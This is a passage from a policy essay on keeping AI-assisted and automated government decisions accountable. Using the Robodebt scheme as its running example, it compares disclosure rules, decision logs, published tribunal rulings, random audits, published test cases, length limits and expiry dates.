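Disclosing the use of AI takes little effort, and some governments already require it. The *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* tell city staff to cite their use of AI and record it on a form. But more than 40% of US public employees used AI at work in 2025, according to Transformer, and readers learn very little from a label that appears on nearly every document. A statement of who checked the draft and which choices came from the AI would be more useful. Someone also has to enforce the requirement. Carney cites a February 2026 evaluation which found that Australian departments were inconsistent in publishing the AI and automation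 statements that government policy requires.

Logs would help more, provided people can see them. If Robodebt's notices had listed the assumed income for each fortnight, the student in the example would have seen $500 listed for each of 13 fortnights without work. The log for a law that AI helped draft should include the prompts and each draft. A model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, but readers can still check the facts it used and the sections it cited.

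Appeals correct individual mistakes, but they can stop a faulty system only if the tribunal publishes its rulings and the agency either follows them or appeals. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level decisions. Australia's new tribunal can do this, and can also report systemic faults to ministers. By the end of July 2025, it had published 104 social security decisions, about 2% of the number it had finalised. There are signs of improvement, though. After a 2024 ruling on a similar fault in how it allocated income to fortnights, the department suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly.

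Unlike random audits, appeals also depend on who complains. If a quarter of a system's decisions are wrong, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one mistake. The inquiry recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, but in July 2026 it was still only promising to develop a framework for automated decisions.

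Published test cases would have caught Robodebt earliest, because a single invented person who worked for half the year would have been enough to reveal the error. A regulator could publish 200 such cases for the battery law, including one about a firm with a 45% shareholder, and require every official program to give the published answers. Firms could run their own AI on the same cases, so a disagreement over the meaning of "controls" would come up before anyone had to pay a fine. The cases can't cover situations that nobody has imagined, and courts would have to be free to overrule a published answer.

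A length limit controls only how long the rules are, so it would not have stopped Robodebt, whose formula fits in one sentence. Drafters who reach the limit can also move detail into guidance or software, which fewer people read, or use vague wording such as Montana's "reasonable" speed.

Expiry dates force someone to look at a rule again. If Robodebt had needed renewal after two years, the decision would have come in 2017, soon after newspapers reported many false debts. Ministers were defending the scheme at the time and might have renewed it anyway. Putting expiry dates on a whole rulebook would also create a lot of work. If the nearly 200,000 US federal regulations each expired after ten years, agencies would have to review about 20,000 a year. At 40 hours per review, that would take 400 full-time staff. Agencies would be tempted to let AI write the justifications and renew everything.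 Expiry dates make more sense for automated decision systems, which are fewer and can go wrong faster.
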